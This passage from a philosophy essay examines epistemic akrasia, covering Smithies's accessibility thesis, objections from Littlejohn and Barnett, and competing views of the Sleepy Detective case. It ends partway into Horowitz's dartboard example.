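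7. Therefore the supposition in step 1 is false.

Someone has the attitudes in step 3 if she reads a warning, grants that the evidence is good enough to believe it, and still treats the matter as open. She is omissively akratic. Poirot isn't in this position, and neither is someone who thinks the readings support only a 10 per cent chance of collapse, because neither of them thinks that belief is justified. Smithies's argument is about belief, not credence.

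The arguments for the other three claims have the same form, but the one for negative self-intimation needs the extra premise that a person is irrational if she leaves open both whether a claim is true and whether she has justification to believe it. Smithies finds this unstable in much the same way as believing a claim while leaving open whether the belief is justified. The premise is hard to accept, because an engineer who can't tell whether a week of readings is enough, and so hasn't made up her mind about the bridge, seems merely careful. But this objection affects only negative self-intimation, and the case against akrasia needs only infallibility.

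### Maud and Norman

Alvin Goldman tried to accept infallibility without self-intimation. As a reliabilist, he thought a justified belief had to come from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Laurence BonJour had challenged reliabilism with the story of Maud, who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance and believes because of it that the President is in New York. Her friends have shown her a mass of scientific evidence that no such power is possible. If reliability were all that mattered, her belief would be justified. Goldman agreed with BonJour that it isn't, and added the condition that a belief is unjustified if the believer has justification to think it is unjustified. As Smithies points out, this condition commits Goldman to negative infallibility.

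BonJour also described Norman, whose clairvoyance is equally reliable but who has no evidence for or against the claim that such a power exists. Goldman's extra condition doesn't seem to apply to him. Goldman answered that Norman ought to notice that he has no record of successful clairvoyance and conclude that he has no such power. Smithies replies that this may be the first time Norman's power has operated, so he could hardly expect a record. Norman would then have justification for thinking "the President is in New York, but it is an open question whether I have justification to believe it".

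Goldman could avoid this by insisting that Norman must have justification for a view one way or the other about whether his belief is justified. But that would commit Goldman to positive self-intimation, which he wanted to reject. If Norman has justification for his belief about the President, then by negative infallibility he doesn't have justification to think that he lacks it. Since he must have justification for one view or the other, he has justification to think that he has it.

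Smithies's dilemma is persuasive for anyone who shares his reaction to Norman. But a reliabilist who thinks Norman's belief is justified can still hold that Maud's isn't, and therefore condemn akrasia without accepting the whole accessibility thesis.

### The argument in the 2019 book

Smithies developed the case in *The Epistemic Role of Consciousness* (2019). Howell writes in a review of the book that chapter seven defends the positive half of the accessibility thesis, which Smithies now calls the JJ principle. Besides the clairvoyants, Smithies appeals to the victim of an evil demon who feeds her illusory experiences. Her senses are unreliable, but she seems no less reasonable than we are. If so, facts outside her mind that she can't detect don't determine what she has justification to believe.

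Chapter eight adds an argument from reflection. Smithies writes, in a sentence Howell quotes, that "justification is the epistemic property that makes our beliefs stable under reflection". If the engineer reflects well on whether she has any justification for believing that the bridge is safe, and decides that she has none, she will give up the belief. This gives Smithies a reason to condemn akrasia that doesn't depend on how absurd a sentence sounds. But the reflection has to be very good, because the engineer who has talked herself out of trusting gauges could reflect at length and still be satisfied with her belief.

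In chapter nine, Smithies argues that akrasia is always irrational and takes this as further support for the JJ principle, which in turn explains why akrasia is irrational. This need not be circular, since a detective can infer from a footprint that the gardener was in the room and then explain the footprint by the gardener's visit. But the support is only as strong as the claim that akrasia is always irrational. A philosopher who thinks that some akratic combinations are rational already rejects steps like step 4, so she has no reason to accept the conclusion.

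In chapter ten, Smithies considers higher-order evidence, which is evidence about what one's evidence supports. Howell quotes his claim that you "cannot have misleading higher-order evidence about what your first-order evidence supports". Smithies calls this the "upward push" solution. If the strain readings justify the engineer in believing that the bridge is unsafe, she also has justification to believe that the readings justify this belief, whatever a colleague says about her tiredness. The colleague's remark may suggest something false, but it can't justify her in believing that falsehood. This is a surprising claim about someone who hasn't slept for thirty hours, and Smithies needs his account of ideal rationality to make it plausible.

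Smithies also uses consciousness to explain why justification should be accessible. He thinks that what a person has justification to believe depends on her conscious experiences, and on beliefs and other states that appear in conscious thought. She can discover these by introspection and work out by reflection what they justify. Howell doubts that consciousness is essential to the argument. He imagines zombies, creatures physically and functionally identical to us but without consciousness, and suggests that their inner states could play the same part. There would then be accessibility principles for zombies too, and ideal zombies would also avoid akrasia. If Howell is right, a person can accept Smithies's view of akrasia without his theory of consciousness.

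### Ideal rationality and the threat of a regress

The accessibility thesis also applies to its own results. If the engineer has justification to believe that the bridge is unsafe, then she has justification to believe that she has it, justification to believe that she has that, and so on for ever. BonJour held that a justified belief must rest on further justified beliefs about why it is likely to be true. Smithies thinks this requirement, unlike the accessibility thesis, leads to a vicious regress, because nobody could have a justified belief without first having infinitely many. It would also deny justified beliefs to anyone who lacks the concept of justification.

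Smithies avoids both problems by making his thesis about what people have justification to believe rather than the beliefs they hold. The engineer can base her belief about the bridge directly on the readings. Infinitely many higher justifications are available to her, but she needn't use any of them, so the regress is harmless.

But nobody can entertain the thousandth claim in the series, and it may seem odd that the engineer could have justification for a belief she can't form. Smithies replies that drugs, brainwashing or mental illness can leave a person unable to believe what her evidence supports. We excuse her, but her evidence still supports the belief. He treats justification as an ideal that may be beyond human beings, like perfect play in chess. We can still judge people by how close they come to it. The logician Gottlob Frege, for example, believed an axiom of set theory that turned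 out to lead to contradiction. His belief met ordinary standards of justification, although it would not have survived ideal reflection on the paradoxes that Bertrand Russell later found.

In *Belief and Self-Knowledge*, Smithies compares mistakes about one's own mind with mistakes about logic. The best formal theories of rationality require certainty about every logical truth. Yet it would seem foolish to remain certain of your proof if several eminent logicians assured you that it was faulty, or if you learned that you had taken a drug that distorts reasoning. Smithies distinguishes ideal rationality, which requires a perfect response to the logical facts, from non-ideal rationality, which makes allowance for human weakness and may require a person to rely on outside signs of whether she has reasoned well. An ideal reasoner would not need such signs, but people do, and they would often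 do worse if they imitated an ideal reasoner.

This makes his view about the tired engineer easier to accept. By the ideal standard, she should remain confident in her correct calculation, but by a standard suited to someone who hasn't slept, she may do better to trust her colleague. It also weakens the claim that akrasia is always irrational, because Smithies says that non-ideal rationality sometimes permits, and even requires, the incoherence that Moorean conjunctions express. His conclusion is therefore that akrasia always falls short of perfect rationality, which doesn't imply that every akratic person is thinking worse than she should, given her limits. Much of the apparent disagreement between Smithies and the defenders of rational akrasia may arise because they use different standards.

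### Littlejohn's objection

In *A Note Concerning Justification and Access*, Littlejohn agrees that the Moorean combinations are irrational but rejects step 5 of the derivation. He thinks a person can have justification for each of two attitudes that she can't rationally hold together. Suppose a parent is making the children a snack. She has good enough reason to fill the bowl with ice cream and good enough reason to fill it with pickles. It would be irrational to intend both, but only because the two intentions don't fit together.

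Smithies can answer that belief is different from choosing a snack. Two snacks may be equally good, but he uses "justification" for the single most reasonable attitude to a claim, so two different attitudes to the same claim can't both be justified. Littlejohn doubts that there is always a single most reasonable attitude. When two people hear the same witness, one may believe her while the other still thinks the question open, and both responses seem reasonable to Littlejohn.

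This disagreement matters for the omissive form. If evidence can permit belief without requiring it, a reader may think it reasonable either to believe a warning or to wait. She isn't akratic if she waits, because she is following her judgement. Waiting is akratic only if she thinks belief is the only reasonable attitude given the evidence.

Littlejohn's main example is William, a pragmatist philosopher who thinks that people may sometimes believe a claim because believing it would serve their ends, provided that the evidence for and against it is equally balanced and they know that no more is coming. Suppose William wonders whether his late brother had forgiven him. The evidence is evenly balanced, and believing that he had would comfort William. Littlejohn asks us to assume that pragmatism is false, so William lacks justification for the belief. But William has considered many examples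 carefully, and they support pragmatism. He therefore seems to have justification for believing that he has justification, and if he does, positive infallibility is false.

This example is hard to answer. Littlejohn assumes that evidence determines what we have justification to believe about justification, that inconclusive evidence can be good enough to justify belief, and that different people can have good evidence for incompatible theories. He thinks it would be arbitrary to say that the evidence for a false theory of justification can never be strong enough.

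Smithies's best reply is that he applies the same restriction to logic, where it looks less arbitrary. On the formal theories he has in mind, no amount of testimony makes it ideally rational to believe a logical falsehood. If perfect reflection would also reveal the true theory of justification, an ideal thinker in William's place would see that pragmatism is false. William is reasonable only by human standards. This reply is consistent, but it makes ideal justification very hard to attain. Philosophers have argued about justification for centuries, and on Smithies's view, all those who accepted a wrong theory lacked ideal justification for it, however good their arguments were.

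### Can forming a belief destroy the reasons for it?

Smithies describes an exception to step 5. A fan might have every reason to believe that her team will lose and know that she can't bring herself to believe it. She would then have justification for both parts of "my team will lose, and I don't believe that it will". But she couldn't rationally believe both, because believing that the team will lose would destroy her evidence that she doesn't believe it. Smithies calls this kind of justification "finkish". Step 5 therefore needs a restriction, and he has to show that akratic combinations are not another exception.

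An opponent could say that the engineer has justification to believe that the bridge is unsafe, and also has justification to judge that she lacks this justification, but destroys the first as soon as she makes the judgement. Michael Bergmann held a related view, that thinking one's belief is unjustified is enough to make it so. Smithies answers that an unreasonable judgement can stop someone from holding a belief justifiably without removing her reasons for it. If the engineer decides on a whim that the readings prove nothing, she can no longer justifiably hold her belief about the bridge. But the readings still support that belief, and the most reasonable thing for her to do is give up the judgement she made on a whim.

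The answer works for whims, but Littlejohn asks about doubts that are not unreasonable. A friend is about to throw away a lottery ticket because it is so unlikely to win. You begin to wonder whether a low probability is ever enough to justify believing outright that a ticket has lost. Even if it is, Littlejohn thinks you would now be reasonable to suspend judgement, and it would be odd to dismiss the doubt for no reason. Smithies could again say that an ideal thinker would have no such doubt, but he needs this reply so often that the accessibility thesis begins to look true only of ideal thinkers.

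In the same lottery example, Littlejohn recommends suspending judgement both about whether the ticket will lose and about whether the odds justify believing that it will, but later in the paper he agrees with Smithies that this pair of attitudes is irrational. He would do better to reject Smithies's claim, as the example of the careful engineer suggests.

Littlejohn also argues that Smithies's method proves too much. "The page is more than eight inches from my face, but I don't know that it is" sounds as bad as the sentences about justification. By the same reasoning, a person has justification to believe something only if she has justification to believe that she is in a position to know it. The argument can be repeated, so she must also have justification to believe that she is in a position to know that she is in a position to know it, and so on without end. But because people judge distances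 by eye only roughly, many philosophers conclude that someone can know that the page is more than eight inches away without being in a position to know that she knows it. If she accepts their argument, she knows that the series stops somewhere, and it would follow, absurdly, that she has no justification for her original belief.

Smithies accepts the first step, endorsing in a note to *Belief and Self-Knowledge* the principle that it is rational to believe something only if it is rational to believe that one is in a position to know it. Howell reports that Smithies answers arguments about inexact knowledge by saying they show limits on the justified beliefs imperfect people can form, not on what they have justification to believe. His position is consistent, but this answer is unlikely to reassure readers who find Littlejohn's result absurd.

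Littlejohn has his own explanation of why akrasia is irrational. He understands rationality as doing what makes sense from one's own point of view. It makes sense to serve a guest petrol and tonic if you have good reason to think the bottle contains gin. Suppose the engineer aims to believe only what she knows. If she thinks she has no justification for believing the bridge is safe, she must also think she doesn't know it is safe, so believing it makes no sense given her aim. Smithies had objected that appeals to knowledge couldn't explain what is wrong with believing "*p*, and it is an open question whether I know *p*". Littlejohn answers that someone with this aim who believes that takes a risk she has no reason to take.

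Littlejohn's explanation seems at least as good as Smithies's, and it doesn't require infallibility about anything. It also distinguishes having good reason for both halves of an akratic combination from rationally holding them together. Littlejohn thinks that a person could do the first but not the second, while Smithies thinks that, by ideal standards, she couldn't even do the first. Both views imply that something is wrong with the engineer's state of mind, and the accessibility thesis is only one way of explaining what is wrong with it.

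### Barnett's challenge to self-knowledge requirements

The accessibility thesis also depends on people having access to their own beliefs. A person's beliefs help determine what else she has justification to believe, so she can't always work that out without knowing what she already believes. Smithies holds that rational thinkers know all their beliefs, and Gertler (2022), in *Smithies on Self-Knowledge of Beliefs*, describes this view as an important part of his larger project. Smithies supports it with Moore's original example. He thinks we can explain why it is irrational to believe "it will rain, but I don't believe it will" only if rationality requires us to know what we believe.

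Barnett, in *Self-Knowledge Requirements and Moore's Paradox*, replies that philosophers have shown only that it is irrational to *assert* such things. The usual argument about belief is that anyone who believed the sentence would make it false, and that a rational person could foresee this. Barnett answers with the case of Sylvie, who knows an oracle whose predictions have always come true. Today it predicts that she will not now come to believe any new conjunctions, that is, any claims of the form "*a* and *b*". Sylvie has excellent reason to believe "the oracle has predicted this, and its prediction is true", but this is itself a new conjunction, so believing it would make it false. Barnett thinks she should still believe it. It would be foolish to press a button that gave her the belief, but she is asking whether the claim is true, not deciding which beliefs to give herself, and her evidence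 indicates that it is true.

Barnett then explains why the assertions are absurd without assuming that the corresponding beliefs are irrational. Sadie is taking an exam in which she loses many marks for endorsing a false statement and gains a few for endorsing a true one. The first statement is "It will rain, but I, Sadie, don't believe that it will rain". Even if her own behaviour gives her good evidence that this is true, she shouldn't endorse it, because endorsing it would be a sign that she does believe it will rain. Barnett compares her with Paul, who has a button that would kill all psychopaths. Paul is confident that he isn't a psychopath, but certain that only a psychopath would press the button. He shouldn't press it, because doing so would be evidence that he was about to kill himself.

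Smithies can accept much of this. He can say that Sylvie's justification is finkish, meaning that her evidence supports the conjunction but she would lose that evidence by forming the belief. Barnett himself allows that once Sylvie believes the conjunction and notices that she does, she has reason to change her mind. They still disagree about whether a perfectly rational person could fail to notice what she believes. Smithies has another argument that she couldn't, which doesn't rely on Moore's paradox. He says a demon could deceive a person about the world without making her irrational, but not about her own beliefs and experiences. Someone who shares Barnett's doubts might reasonably ask why she couldn't be rational while deceived about her beliefs too, if she had misleading evidence about them.

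Barnett's explanation of Sadie's case doesn't easily apply to akrasia. If the engineer believes "the bridge is unsafe, but I have no justification for believing it", her belief doesn't make the sentence false. If she endorsed it on an exam, we would have evidence that she thinks the bridge is unsafe, but little evidence that she has justification for thinking so. Something else must explain why the sentence sounds absurd, and Barnett doesn't claim to explain it. He lists the enkratic principle among requirements that philosophers have proposed, and says he isn't sure about all of them. His argument is therefore a stronger objection to the self-knowledge that Smithies needs for the accessibility thesis than to the verdict that akratic belief is irrational. Littlejohn's explanation of that verdict doesn't require anyone to know all of their own beliefs.

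## What should you believe when warned that your reasoning is faulty?

Sam is a police detective looking for a jewel thief. He knows that the evidence in his file points strongly to one of many suspects. Late one night, after hours of cracking codes and studying photographs and letters, he correctly works out that it points to Lucy, and he becomes confident that she is the thief. He calls his partner, Alex, who can tell that he has been up all night. She tells him that his late-night reasoning was sloppy on nine of the last ten occasions. She says he is always very confident at such times and almost always wrong about what the evidence supports, so it probably doesn't support Lucy now. Sam had never thought about his record, but he has good reason to trust Alex, and he believes her.

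Sophie Horowitz published this case, the Sleepy Detective, in a 2014 paper. Sam is in much the same position as the tired engineer. Everything Alex says about his record is true, but it misleads him, because tonight he happens to have reasoned well. Andersen (2024), in *Logical Akrasia*, sorts the answers philosophers have given into three views:

- *Conciliatory:* Sam should become less confident that the file supports Lucy's guilt, and less confident that she is guilty. Richard Feldman, David Christensen and Horowitz favour this answer.
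- *Steadfast:* Sam should stay confident of both, because he was right. Michael Titelbaum defends this.
- *Level-splitting:* Sam should stay confident that Lucy is guilty, but accept that the file probably doesn't support this. Allen Coates, Maria Lasonen-Aarnio and Brian Weatherson defend answers of this kind.

Only level-splitting leaves Sam epistemically akratic.

### Why the warning should change Sam's mind

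One reason Andersen gives for the conciliatory view is that, from Sam's perspective, nothing defeats Alex's warning. The case against Lucy seems clear to Sam, but his conclusions seemed just as clear on the nights when he was wrong. If he went through the file again, he would be checking one piece of tired reasoning with another.

Christensen gives more ordinary examples, in which someone might get psychological evidence that he is biased towards his own children, or that he is sexist and so likely to underrate women's CVs when ranking job applicants. If he reread the CVs, still rated the men higher and left his ranking alone, he would have missed the point of the evidence.

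To get from a conclusion about the file to one about Lucy, Sam needs a connection between what the file supports and who stole the jewels. Horowitz (2014) offers one in *Evidence as a guide to truth*, arguing that believing what our evidence supports is our best bet for learning what the world is like, so our beliefs about the evidence should fit our beliefs about the world. Suppose that when a file like Sam's favours a suspect, that suspect is guilty 95 per cent of the time. After talking to Alex, Sam thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that his file favours Lucy. If it favours someone else, the chance that Lucy is guilty is at most 5 per cent. His credence in her guilt should then be no higher than 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.14.

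Oddly, on the conciliatory view, a well-rested colleague who had read the same file and overheard the call would have no reason to change her mind about Lucy. The codes, photographs and letters still support what they supported before, and the other two views both start from this fact.

### Titelbaum's argument for ignoring the warning

In *Rationality's Fixed Point*, Titelbaum defends steadfastness by starting from the enkratic principle, which most philosophers accept, and arguing that nobody can rationally be mistaken about what rationality requires. This is a much better foundation than the fact that Sam was right, which can look like mere hindsight because Sam doesn't know it.

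He uses "situation" for whatever determines which attitudes are rational for a person at a given time, such as her evidence. An attitude is *required* in a situation if every rationally flawless combination of attitudes includes it, *permitted* if at least one does, and *forbidden* if none does. These terms only evaluate a person's state of mind. They aren't advice on how to improve it, and they don't imply that she deserves blame.

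Titelbaum's basic argument, applied to Sam before the telephone call, is this:

1. Suppose that Sam's situation requires him to believe that Lucy is guilty, but permits him to believe that this belief is forbidden.
2. Then there is a flawless combination of attitudes that includes "I am forbidden to believe that Lucy is guilty".
3. If that combination leaves out the belief that Lucy is guilty, then his situation doesn't require the belief after all, which contradicts step 1.
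4. If the combination includes the belief that Lucy is guilty, then Sam believes something while believing that rationality forbids it. By the enkratic principle the combination is flawed, which contradicts step 2.
5. Therefore the supposition is false. Where rationality requires an attitude, it never permits the belief that the attitude is forbidden.

The argument is valid, and its conclusion is surprising because Titelbaum derives a limit on what evidence can support from the enkratic principle, which only rules out certain combinations of attitudes. Whatever Sam hears, if his total evidence requires him to believe that Lucy is guilty, it can't also justify him in thinking that it forbids that belief.

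So far the conclusion covers only mistakes about one's own present situation, and a conciliatory philosopher can accept it. She will say that Sam's situation changed when Alex spoke, that his total evidence now makes confidence in Lucy's guilt irrational, and that he is right to think so. To challenge her view, Titelbaum needs to show that Sam's false belief about what the file supported before the call is also irrational.

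Titelbaum argues for this by considering what the rules of rationality could be. Imagine a rule that a person must believe whatever others tell her. Someone tells her that believing testimony is always irrational. If she follows the rule, she believes this because she was told it, while thinking that rationality forbids her to. The rule could make an exception for testimony that contradicts it, but he shows that several rules can still combine to cause the same problem. Suppose that she can see her hands, and someone tells her, "Either believing testimony is irrational or you have no hands." This doesn't contradict the rule about testimony, so she believes it. She also believes her eyes. Logic then requires her to conclude that believing testimony is irrational, which makes her akratic again.

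Titelbaum proposes giving every such rule an exception for claims that contradict an a priori truth about what rationality requires, meaning a truth people can know by reflection alone. He considers limiting the exception to truths about the person's own current situation, but rejects this as ad hoc. If people can work out by reflection what their own evidence requires, they can do the same for evidence they had yesterday or for someone else's evidence. This leads to what he calls the Fixed Point Thesis, that "mistakes about the requirements of rationality are mistakes of rationality".

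Titelbaum applies the Fixed Point Thesis to a disagreement between two people who are equally good at arithmetic. Greg and Ben work on the same problem, and Greg gets it right while Ben makes a mistake. Most philosophers think Greg should lose some confidence when they compare answers. They can argue that Greg should surely defer to a thousand expert mathematicians who disagreed with him, and that one equal seems to differ from a thousand experts only in degree. Titelbaum uses the same comparison to argue the opposite. The experts would be telling Greg that his original figures entail a different answer. If he could rationally believe them, he would have a rational but false belief about what those figures required him to think, which the Fixed Point Thesis rules out. So neither the experts nor Ben should persuade him. By the same reasoning, Alex should not persuade Sam that the file fails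 to support Lucy's guilt.

Titelbaum defends giving truths about rationality this protection against the view of the philosopher Daniel Garber, who thought that not knowing the least prime number above a million is no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds. Titelbaum replies that a theory can't treat all truths alike and still tell people how to reason. For example, some formal theories let a person be less than certain that if all humans are mortal, then Socrates is. But such a theory may also let her be more confident that all humans are mortal than that Socrates is, and it may no longer count his mortality as evidence for the general claim. If she is allowed to doubt the truth behind an inference, she isn't required to make it. At least for simple cases, this is a good answer to Greco's puzzle about why people can't have justified false beliefs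 about justification.

Titelbaum leaves open that rationality may fault people only for missing what is sufficiently obvious or accessible to them. Greg's sum meets that condition. But what hours of coded letters support may not be obvious or accessible to Sam, who hasn't slept, and if it isn't, the thesis doesn't condemn him for agreeing with Alex. Titelbaum could answer that Sam has already seen the connection between the file and Lucy. He says Greg can still recognise what the figures entail after learning about Ben's answer.

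The natural objection is that Greg can't tell that he is the one who got it right. Titelbaum answers that his rule is conditional and covers only what people should do *if* they read their evidence correctly. It isn't meant to help them work out whether they did, and if Ben wrongly thinks that it applies to him, that mistake comes from misreading the evidence in the first place. This reply successfully defends the rule's truth. But people need advice when someone warns them about their reasoning, and if Sam had tried to follow this rule on each of the last ten nights, he would have stuck to his first conclusion every night that his reasoning was sloppy.

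The step from Sam's own situation to other situations is also weak. Suppose that after the call he suspends judgement about Lucy and believes, falsely, that the file never supported her guilt. These attitudes fit together. The enkratic principle rules out believing something while thinking that one's *present* situation forbids it, and Sam isn't doing that. Titelbaum must therefore rely on his claim that a narrower exception would be arbitrary. That claim is plausible but much easier to doubt than the enkratic principle, so a philosopher can reject akrasia and still side with Alex.

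### Why Sam's evidence might support both

Level-splitters think that the steadfast and conciliatory views are each half right. They hold that the file still supports Lucy's guilt, while Alex's warning supports the judgement that the file doesn't support it. Coates imagines a similar case, in which Watson reasons correctly to a conclusion about who committed a murder, and Sherlock Holmes then gives him reason to think that he reasoned badly.

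Timothy Williamson's example of a long proof makes the position look more natural. Leon, in *Has Horowitz Split Level-Splitting?*, describes a logician who knows a long series of claims and competently deduces their conjunction. What she knows guarantees the conclusion, so its probability on her evidence is 1. But she knows that people often make errors in long deductions, so it is also highly probable on her evidence that she has made one and doesn't know the conclusion. If she believes what is probable on her evidence, she will be confident both of the conclusion and that she doesn't know it.

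In *Enkrasia or evidentialism?*, Lasonen-Aarnio generalises the point by arguing that anyone who follows evidence that is badly misleading about what it supports will be akratic. She would rather give up the enkratic principle than the demand to follow the evidence.

A conciliatory philosopher might try to avoid the problem by building warnings into the rule for belief. The rule could say that a person may believe a claim only if her evidence makes it sufficiently likely, *and* the chance, on her evidence, that this first condition fails is at most 50 per cent. Lasonen-Aarnio replies that evidence can also mislead about whether this longer rule applies. Suppose that Sam's evidence does make Lucy's guilt sufficiently likely, and puts the chance that it fails to do so at only 30 per cent. The rule lets him believe that she is guilty. But suppose he also has misleading evidence that makes it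 95 per cent likely that the 30 per cent figure is really above 50. The rule then also lets him believe that he isn't permitted to believe she is guilty. Adding further conditions doesn't solve the problem as long as people can have misleading evidence about whether those conditions hold. Titelbaum's exception for truths about rationality would solve it, but it implies that no testimony, from any number of experts, can justify a false belief about what a body of evidence supports.

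Weatherson argues for level-splitting using a case about action. Frances rightly believes that she should lie when doing so would prevent a serious wrong. Then brilliant Kantian professors give her arguments that lying is always wrong, and she can't answer them. A man with an axe comes to her door looking for her flatmate, who is hiding inside. If she says that the flatmate is at the police station across the road, the man will go there and the police will arrest him. Weatherson thinks that she should tell this lie but that, given her professors' expertise, she should also believe that lying would be wrong.

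Titelbaum objects that the same facts bear on both questions. If the professors have thought deeply about ethics and have usually been right, Frances has reason to believe their conclusions and just as much reason to behave as they recommend. The objection is stronger in Sam's case. If Alex knows enough about Sam's late-night reasoning for him to accept her opinion of his conclusion, it is hard to see why he should keep believing that conclusion.

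### Horowitz's argument against level-splitting

Horowitz asks what happens when Sam puts his two beliefs together. He can use both as premises:

1. Lucy is the thief.
2. My evidence doesn't support the claim that Lucy is the thief.
3. Therefore I got lucky, since I have reached the truth without evidence that supports it.

The problem gets worse because Sam knows that the file strongly supports the guilt of one of the suspects. If that suspect isn't Lucy, it is someone innocent, so Sam can conclude that the file is misleading. But nothing he has learned suggests this. Alex told him that he was sleepy, which doesn't affect what is in the file. Horowitz makes the same point with a version in which Alex tells Sam that someone has spiked his coffee with a drug that distorts reasoning. Nobody has, but he has reason to believe her. Her warning gives him grounds for doubting his own verdict, but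 it would be absurd to treat it as grounds for thinking that the evidence points to the wrong person.

Sam could respond to every warning this way. He could agree that he had probably misread the file, keep believing his suspect is guilty, and infer that the file happened to be misleading. No warning about his reasoning would ever change his mind about a crime. A level-splitter can answer that Sam is entitled to do this only on nights when he has reasoned well, because on other nights his evidence doesn't support his suspect's guilt. That is true, but Sam can't tell which nights those are, so the answer has the same weakness as Titelbaum's conditional rule.

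The beliefs also lead to strange bets. If Sam is 90 per cent confident that Lucy is guilty, he should be willing to stake nine pounds against one on her guilt. If he is also 90 per cent confident that his evidence doesn't justify those odds, he should be willing to stake another nine pounds against one that the first bet was unreasonable. Each bet makes sense given the belief behind it, but someone who would take both is treating what his evidence supports as if it had nothing to do with what is true.

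Horowitz makes exceptions for akratic combinations in unusual cases where people have reason beforehand to expect their evidence to mislead them, such as judging where a dart has landed on an unmarked board. Sam had no such reason, since he expected a good file to point to the thief.

### How level-splitters reply

Leon argues that a level-splitter needn't draw the conclusion that Horowitz finds absurd. A warning about spiked coffee may take away Sam's reason for thinking the file supports Lucy's guilt without giving him any reason to think it supports her innocence. He could have no opinion about which of the two it supports, or he could become less confident that Lucy is guilty.

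If Sam becomes much less confident of Lucy's guilt, he has given up level-splitting and taken the conciliatory advice. He could instead have no opinion about whom the file incriminates. That is more promising, but it doesn't fit Horowitz's story, in which the file strongly supports *someone's* guilt. It fits the long proof better, because a proof with an error supports nothing, so the logician who suspects an error has no reason to think her evidence supports the opposite conclusion. She still has to say that if her conclusion is true, she was lucky to reach it, but this is less embarrassing than Sam's claim that his file incriminates an innocent person.

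Lasonen-Aarnio argues against the enkratic principle. In her example, a person counts as believing a claim when her credence in it is at least 0.9. This person is 0.9 confident that her evidence supports a credence of 0.89, and 0.1 confident that it supports 0.99. A natural way to respect her uncertainty is to adopt the average, weighted by her confidence in each figure: 0.9 × 0.89 + 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.9. She is then akratic despite being careful at every step, because she believes the claim while also believing, with 0.9 confidence, that her evidence supports a credence just too low for belief.

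This is a difficulty for anyone who thinks that belief must always match the believer's judgement of the evidence, but it helps Sam much less. The gap in Lasonen-Aarnio's example is only a hundredth, and it appears only because the person *has* taken account of her doubts. If Sam averaged in the same way, his credence in Lucy's guilt would fall sharply. The example suggests that the two levels should constrain each other without always agreeing exactly. Dorst, in *Evidence*, contrasts "splitters", who allow the levels to disagree, with "mergers", who allow no disagreement and so end up holding that it is irrational to be uncertain about what one's evidence supports. He thinks both views appeal to people because attempts to find a principled position in between have failed. Sam seems to need such a position, because Alex has given him good reason to be uncertain, and he shouldn't ignore that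 uncertainty when he thinks about Lucy.

Lasonen-Aarnio also replies to the objection that akratic thoughts sound absurd. Like Littlejohn, she says that a rule to believe only what one knows would explain the absurdity without a special rule against akrasia. But as she admits, this explanation doesn't cover high confidence, since people can properly be confident of things that turn out to be false. So it doesn't cover Sam's bets, which require only confidence.

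Christensen has since accepted that akrasia is not irrational in itself. He holds that it is rational in certain cases, and that typical akratic beliefs are irrational for a deeper reason, independent of their being akratic. The conciliatory view of Sam therefore doesn't depend on the enkratic principle. If a warning about his reasoning is evidence that his conclusion is less likely to be true, Sam should lower his confidence in Lucy's guilt, whether or not there is also a rule against akrasia.

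### Evidence and coherence in conflict

In *The Conflict of Evidence and Coherence* (2018), Worsnip accepts that evidence can support both halves of an akratic combination, but he doesn't conclude that the combination is fully rational. He thinks one standard requires people to respond properly to their evidence and another requires their attitudes to fit together. A person can usually meet both, but not when her evidence misleads her about what it supports.

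*Misleading higher-order evidence and rationality* describes a pilot who correctly calculates that she has enough fuel to reach her destination, which is entailed by her figures for fuel level, distance and rate of consumption. Her co-pilot, who has the same figures, wrongly tells her that she has miscalculated. On a view like Worsnip's, her evidence supports believing that she has enough fuel, and also supports believing that her evidence doesn't support this. She goes against the figures if she gives up the first belief, and against the co-pilot's testimony if she gives up the second. If she keeps both, she follows all her evidence but is incoherent.

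If Worsnip is right, someone can respond perfectly to her reasons and still be incoherent, which many philosophers have assumed is impossible. The demand for coherence then needs its own justification. He can also explain why both sides in the dispute about Sam seem to have a point, since level-splitters are describing what the evidence supports and their critics are describing a failure of coherence. But Sam still has to decide what to think about Lucy, and telling him that he will fall short of one standard or the other doesn't help him choose.

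The conflict also arises only if the pilot's total evidence supports both beliefs. A conciliatory philosopher will deny this and can say that once the co-pilot has spoken, the evidence no longer supports confidence that there is enough fuel. The figures still entail that there is enough, but a person who has reason to doubt that she can follow an entailment may not be entitled to rely on it. Worsnip's view can't settle the dispute about whether warnings defeat justification, because it assumes that in some cases they don't.

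### Justified beliefs and bad dispositions

Lasonen-Aarnio wants to avoid two competing standards of rationality. In her view, Sam's belief that Lucy is guilty can remain rational after Alex's warning, because Sam's evidence still supports it. She explains what is wrong with Sam in terms of the dispositions he shows in keeping the belief.

If a person knows that her evidence doesn't support a claim, she has a conclusive reason not to believe it, and seeing that reason takes hardly any skill. Competent thinkers respond to reasons of this kind. The akratic person thinks she has such a reason but keeps believing the claim. Her judgement happens to be false, so the evidence does support her belief. But someone who can ignore her own judgement in this way would probably also ignore it when it was true. Lasonen-Aarnio says people in such cases can follow their evidence only by displaying a kind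 of epistemic vice. She develops the view further in a 2026 book.

People often separate success from good habits in this way. An office worker who stays at her desk during a false fire alarm gets more work done than her colleagues who evacuate. But if she stayed because she ignores all alarms, she has a habit that could kill her, and we can criticise it even though there was no fire this time.

The account handles Horowitz's argument well. It explains why we recoil when Sam says that he accepts the warning and still believes that Lucy did it, since a detective who thinks like that will accuse innocent people on most late nights. It also explains why Sam seems open to criticism even though he is right about Lucy. And it doesn't require the claim that evidence can never mislead us about what it supports, which was the hardest part of Titelbaum's and Smithies's views to accept.

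The weakness of Lasonen-Aarnio's view is that calling a belief "rational" now gives Sam little guidance. He can't ignore only the misleading warnings, because he can't tell which they are. He can only be disposed to heed Alex's warnings or to ignore them. If good dispositions would lead him to give up his confidence in Lucy's guilt, then Lasonen-Aarnio and the conciliatory philosophers would give him the same advice. They disagree about whether his evidence still supported the belief he gives up. That question is important in the theory of evidence, but Sam doesn't need to answer it before getting some sleep and asking a rested colleague to read the file.

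## Can it ever be rational to believe what you think your evidence does not support?

Horowitz thinks it would be irrational for Sam, the sleepy detective, to be akratic about Lucy's guilt, but she thinks akrasia can be rational in her example about a game of darts.

### The dartboard

In her example, as Hawthorne and colleagues report it, you throw a dart at a large blank board on which it can land only at grid points an inch apart. You are good at judging where it landed, but you might mistake its position for the next point up, down, left or right. You know you are never off by more than that.

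Suppose the dart lands at (3,3). You can rule out every point except (3,3) and its four neighbours, (3,4), (3,2), (2,3) and (4,3). If you treat the five as equally likely, each gets a credence of 0.2. Your credence in *Ring*, the claim that the dart hit one of the four neighbours, should then be 0.8.

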